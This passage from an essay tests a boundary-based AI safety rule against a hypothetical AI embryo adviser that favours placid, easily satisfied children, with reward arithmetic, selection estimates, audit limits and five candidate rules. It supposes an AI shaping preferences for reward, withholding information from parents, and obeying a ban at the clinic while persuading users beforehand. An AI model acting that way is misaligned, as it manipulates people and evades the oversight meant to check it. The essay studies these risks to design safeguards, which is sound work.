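4. A child is born. Nobody crossed this child's boundary by choosing the embryo, because there was not yet a person with a boundary to cross.
5. The adviser gives the same kind of advice to a million other couples.

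The rule forbids none of these steps, yet a million people now exist partly because the system favoured their temperament.

The third step depends on the status of embryos. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. If it gets one at fertilisation, the rule would forbid discarding embryos, which would rule out most IVF as clinics now practise it. An AI adviser could still affect who is conceived by suggesting a partner, a sperm donor or a better month to try.

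Other critics had already found harms that the rule would not cover. One commenter on Lakin's post imagined Bob, who wants to hurt Steve. Bob creates new minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, but never tells Steve, so Steve himself is never affected. A commenter on the compilation imagined an AI system that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, then stops. Lakin answered that if the system had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. That answer doesn't apply to the embryo adviser, which breaks no agreement.

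Treating this as a refutation would be unfair. Davidad aimed to prevent catastrophes, and Lakin says his proposal covers safety, not full alignment, which would include everything we might want from an AI system. Lakin also asks readers for examples of harm to an agent's safety that involve no crossing. The adviser is a doubtful example because it is hard to name an agent whose safety it harmed.

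### When steering wrongs the parents

The verdict would change if the adviser told a couple that it had ranked embryos for health when it had ranked them for contentment. It would then have deceived two existing people, and Lakin's version of the rule counts manipulation as crossing a mental boundary.

Davidad's test is less clear here because it allows a system to exploit a weakness it did not create. A stimulus unlike anything people normally encounter would cross a boundary, but a familiar sales trick might not. He called advertising a weak point of the concept and wanted additional rules against psychological harm, including "superpersuasion". He also suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, which would rule out honest advisers too.

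Omission is harder to judge than lying or superpersuasion. Suppose a couple ask for the healthiest embryo and two are equally healthy. The adviser suggests the more placid one without mentioning temperament. Everything it says is true, and the couple get what they asked for. Most people would still want to be told about the difference in temperament, but the couple's complaint would be that the adviser withheld information, not that it gave them a worse child.

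In all these cases, only the parents have a complaint. The company could answer it by stating openly that its adviser favours easygoing children. Couples who used the adviser after that would have no grounds to say it had deceived them.

### Why favour people who are easy to satisfy?

Nobody has shown that an AI system selects embryos for its own convenience. The reasons to expect that one would are theoretical, and they start with how developers train such systems.

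Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that standard training methods assume that people's preferences stay the same. The paper's model lets preferences change and lets the AI system change them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, which costs the system 100 points. Afterwards he has become a believer and each further item earns 100 points. Over H steps the total is:

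−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that a measure based on people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has shaped them.

Carroll and colleagues discuss changing a person's mind, but the same arithmetic applies to choosing who is born. If someone who enjoyed conspiracy theories from the start existed instead of Bob, the system would score 100H. There would be no initial loss, because the person who would have objected would never have existed.

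This gives a system a reason to favour contented people only if its score depends on what users think decades from now. If developers reward a chatbot for the current conversation, a baby's future opinions do not affect its reward. Carroll and colleagues find that the period over which a system maximises its reward affects its incentive to influence people, but that shortening this period does not remove every such incentive and can create others.

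Whoever runs the system could also have this motive. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that algorithms on people's phones already affect partner choice, and worries that states or religious groups could bias them toward their own ends. A company might reasonably hope that easygoing children would become loyal customers.

Competition might produce the effect without anybody intending it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems as lineages that people copy and modify, so behaviour that gets a system copied more becomes common. If this holds for AI advisers on reproduction, those whose past advice led to the birth of people who became satisfied users would spread. But those users would take a generation to grow up, and few AI products last that long.

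People would depend more on an AI system if they needed it to have children. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) considers institutions that allow people to reproduce only together with particular AI systems. People who fitted well with the system would then leave more descendants. Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and no country has anything like this.

### Serving values that change

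A related argument concerns AI systems that would learn what people value and act on it. Human values come partly from genes and partly from upbringing and culture. An advanced system would influence both, and so would help shape the values it is supposed to follow. It could do this by changing people, without tampering with its own goal of doing what they value.

Persuasion alone has limits, because each generation is born with much the same needs, such as food, company and fair treatment. Selection and genetic engineering could change those needs. If they made one generation more placid, its children would inherit the change, and the old range of temperaments would not return unless somebody selected for it.

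Suppose parents could avoid having a child with psychopathy, which some psychologists believe is strongly genetic. Most parents would probably do so. In a society with almost no ruthless people, ordinary competitiveness might look like the worst remaining fault, and the next generation of parents might select against that. Each generation would approve of the change it made, but the first might be appalled by the eventual result.

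The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. Designers could tie a system to the values people held just before advanced AI, but this would preserve the prejudices of the time and give little guidance on later inventions. They could forbid it to influence values, but almost any useful answer to a question about children has some influence. They could penalise only fast changes in values, but then someone has to decide how fast is too fast.

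The objection that a very capable system would foresee the drift and avoid it fails unless the system's goal counts the drift as bad. A better objection is that gentler people might be an improvement. If parents decided after open debate that they wanted calmer and more cooperative children, many people would call that progress. The same traits would look sinister if a system had favoured them because calm people make fewer demands, so the objection to that case has to rest on who chose the traits and why.

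### How far could the average move?

The argument about changing values needs large genetic shifts. The formulas for embryo screening show how large they could be.

Suppose the adviser reaches half of all births, and every couple it advises has five embryos and follows its advice. If the score explains 10% of the variation in contentment, each chosen child gains 0.26 SD on average, and the whole generation gains 0.13 SD. Over four generations, or about a century, the gain would reach roughly 0.5 SD, provided that the score stays accurate and the inherited variation does not shrink. The average person would then be as contented as someone at the 70th percentile today. The share of people as discontented as today's least contented 2.3% would fall to about 0.6%.

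A score that explains 10% of the variance is generous for temperament, since the most predictive behavioural scores are for cognitive and educational traits. With a score that explains 1%, the shift is 0.04 SD per generation and 0.16 SD in a century.

An adviser could also influence who has children, without using embryos or genetic tests. Suppose it reached half of all adults, learned their temperaments from conversation, and persuaded the more placid half of its users to have 5% more children than they otherwise would and the other half to have 5% fewer. That is about the effect Brazilian soap operas had on births. If temperament has a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a shift toward placidity of 0.01 SD per generation. To match the embryo adviser, even a system that reached everyone would have to get the more placid half to have a third more children and the other half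 a third fewer.

Changing only who has children with whom would not shift average placidity, as long as every couple had the same number of children. Pairing people of similar temperament would produce more very placid children and more very lively ones.

| Method | Shift in one generation | Shift in about a century |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five embryos, 10% score, half of births | 0.13 SD | 0.52 SD |
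| Best of five embryos, 1% score, half of births | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Best of five embryos, 10% score, 2.5% of births | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Encouraging and discouraging births by 5%, half of adults | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ten laboratory generations, 10% score, 1% of births | under 0.035 | under 0.14 |

Of the methods considered here, only repeated embryo selection in the laboratory could transform a population quickly. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, using a score that explains 10% of the variance in a trait, would raise each child's trait value by up to 3.4 standard deviations (SD). If half of all births were selected this way, the population average would rise by up to 1.7 SD in one generation. But nobody can yet complete one round with human cells, and the estimate doesn't account for inbreeding, the score's declining accuracy or side effects.

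Replacing the people who will be born is far easier. Suppose half of all couples in each generation switched from ordinary conception to IVF on the adviser's recommendation, and the adviser then picked embryos at random. The average would not change, but half of the children would be different people from those who would otherwise have lived. A grandchild would be the same person only if neither its own conception nor either parent's had changed, which has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5²). For a great-grandchild, the chance is less than 1% (0.5 × 0.125²).

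Within three generations, then, almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed, though the population as a whole would have the same traits. An adviser can decide who exists without a better score, but it needs one to shift the next generation's traits in a particular direction.

### What would slow it down

The first children chosen this way would take about twenty years to reach adulthood, and selection over those two decades would produce a shift of at most 0.13 SD, even at 50% uptake. Remaking humanity through selection in three or four generations would require much better scores, a method like iterated selection, or genetic engineering.

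The small share of births that involve IVF is the tightest limit at present. If it stays at about 2.5%, even perfect compliance with the AI's advice would move the average by only 0.007 SD a generation. Laboratory-grown eggs could remove much of IVF's burden on women, but parents would still have to want to conceive in a clinic.

Rival advisers would weaken the effect if they favoured different traits. If only one of four equally sized advisers selected for contentment, the shift would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 SD. But if all four companies rewarded their systems for customer satisfaction, their advice might favour the same traits, and competition would then not help.

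Selection would also leave evidence. An adviser that ranked embryos only by contentment would choose embryos whose scores averaged 1.16 sibling SDs above the family average. An auditor with the scores of all the embryos could usually detect this from a dozen families. If a subtler adviser gave contentment so little weight that its overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.1 with the contentment score, the auditor would need about 500 families, but the shift in contentment scores would also be ten times smaller.

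The auditor would have to suspect the right trait and have access to the records, and somebody would have to pay for the work. Lo and Zhao model a similar difficulty. People who check which AI systems behave well carry the burden themselves, while everyone shares the benefit. When the benefit is shared equally, natural selection in their model favours people who do not check.

The most important limit is that selection is a slow way to get compliant people. An AI system could instead try to persuade living adults to agree, as language models did in the British experiments on political opinions. The biologist Rob Brooks reviewed AI's possible effects on human evolution, including changes in personality, and concluded that cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones in the near term, according to Neuroscience News. People could also lose influence without changing at all. *Gradual Disempowerment*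 (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen step by step as AI systems replace human workers, consumers and officials, even if each system did what its designers intended.

This makes selection by an adviser a minor concern as long as faster methods are available. But a rule that protects only existing people could change that. If the rule stopped the system from manipulating living adults, influencing who is born would be one of the few ways left to obtain a more easily satisfied public. The better the rule worked, the stronger this incentive would be for a system that plans far enough ahead.

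### Five rules that might close the gap

Designers or lawmakers could supplement a boundary rule with the rules below. This section tests each one on the case of an honest adviser that favours contented, compliant children.

| Rule | Blocks | Still permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum level of welfare for everyone born | Choosing embryos with very bad prospects | Selecting contented, compliant people | Officials must judge which lives are good enough |
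| Protection for whoever will exist | Harming or deceiving the children later | Choosing which children exist | Small, unless possible people also count |
| A cap on shifts in a population's traits | Large changes in one direction | Slow changes, and replacing everyone at random | Limits disease prevention as well |
| A ban on AI choosing the target | The adviser's own preference for placid children | The same preference in parents | Less useful advice |
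| Collective consent | Changes that nobody voted for | A majority's taste in children | Overrides parents who disagree |

A welfare floor is an impersonal principle, so it applies even when no one is made worse off. But it would not stop this adviser, because contented people are the least likely to fall below the floor. In the 10% example, a century of selection cuts the number of very discontented people by almost three quarters, which counts as an improvement by the floor's standard. A duty to create the happiest possible people would be worse, since it could require the selection. Lawmakers could also require that future people be able to object and to live independently. This would exclude extreme cases, but someone half an SD more placid than average can do both.

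Protecting whoever will exist would close a gap in the phrase "existing sentient beings". It would forbid a system from poisoning a river that will supply a town in fifty years, whoever lives there by then, and it would forbid the adviser from exploiting the trusting people it had helped to select. It would not forbid the selection itself, because the chosen child had no other life that the adviser took away. Extending the protection to everyone who could exist would be unworkable. Choosing one of five embryos for each of a million children leaves four million embryos unchosen, and a rule that protected all of them would forbid every choice, including a random one.

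If the rule is read as protecting "the next generation, whoever they are", possible populations can be compared. The comparison needs a standard for what makes one population better off, and a standard based on contentment again favours the adviser's choice.

Among these rules, only a cap limits the shift itself. Suppose the law allowed selection to move a trait's average by no more than 0.02 SD per generation. With the 10% score and five embryos, the adviser could select for contentment in only about 8% of births, and the average would change by 0.08 SD over a century. But the same cap would apply to disease. If half of all couples chose the embryo with the lowest risk of type 2 diabetes, the average liability would fall by 0.19 SD, nearly ten times the limit. Exempting diseases would bring back the argument about what belongs on a list.

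A cap also needs a baseline, because later parenthood, migration and television all change who is born, and a regulator would have to separate their effects from the adviser's. That would mean collecting genetic data from a large sample of each generation. Many people would object to the state monitoring the population's genes, even to prevent eugenics.

If AI were banned from choosing the target of selection, an AI adviser could still calculate and report each embryo's risks, but the parents would have to decide which traits mattered and how much. The system's rewards would then no longer influence the direction of selection. The audit described above could help enforce the ban. Parents could still all choose placid children, as many Chinese couples chose sons, but they would do so for their own reasons.

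It is hard for an AI adviser to report on embryos without influencing the choice. Parents will ask which embryo it would pick, and refusing to answer withholds help that they want. Somebody also has to decide which traits appear on the screen, in what order, and how a single "health score" weighs one disease against another. Software trained only to predict pregnancy may favour boys without anyone intending it. A system could also obey the ban at the clinic but spend years beforehand persuading its users that calm children are best, so the ban would have to cover advice about values as well. If it covered all such influence, the system could not say anything useful. Carroll and colleagues met the same difficulty when they compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. All eight either encouraged unwanted influence or were so cautious that the best action was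 often to do nothing.

Collective consent would let a parliament, a referendum or a citizens' assembly decide whether an AI adviser may select for temperament. This responds to the worry that many private choices can add up to a change nobody decided on. But a vote doesn't guarantee against abuse, since elected legislatures passed the American sterilisation laws and a majority could vote to select for compliance. A collective decision also burdens couples who disagree with it, either by forbidding a choice they wanted or by making the adviser's preference the public norm.

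If the trait affects how people vote, selection could also increase support for the policy itself. Suppose voters oppose selection when their readiness to object exceeds a certain level, and half of them are above that level today. After a century of selection with the 10% score, average readiness to object would have fallen by 0.52 SD, and only about 30% of voters would be above that level. The policy would look more popular at each renewal, partly because it had reduced the share of people inclined to oppose it. Requiring each renewal to meet a standard set by the original voters would prevent this, but it would also bind later generations to the judgement of people who died before they were born.
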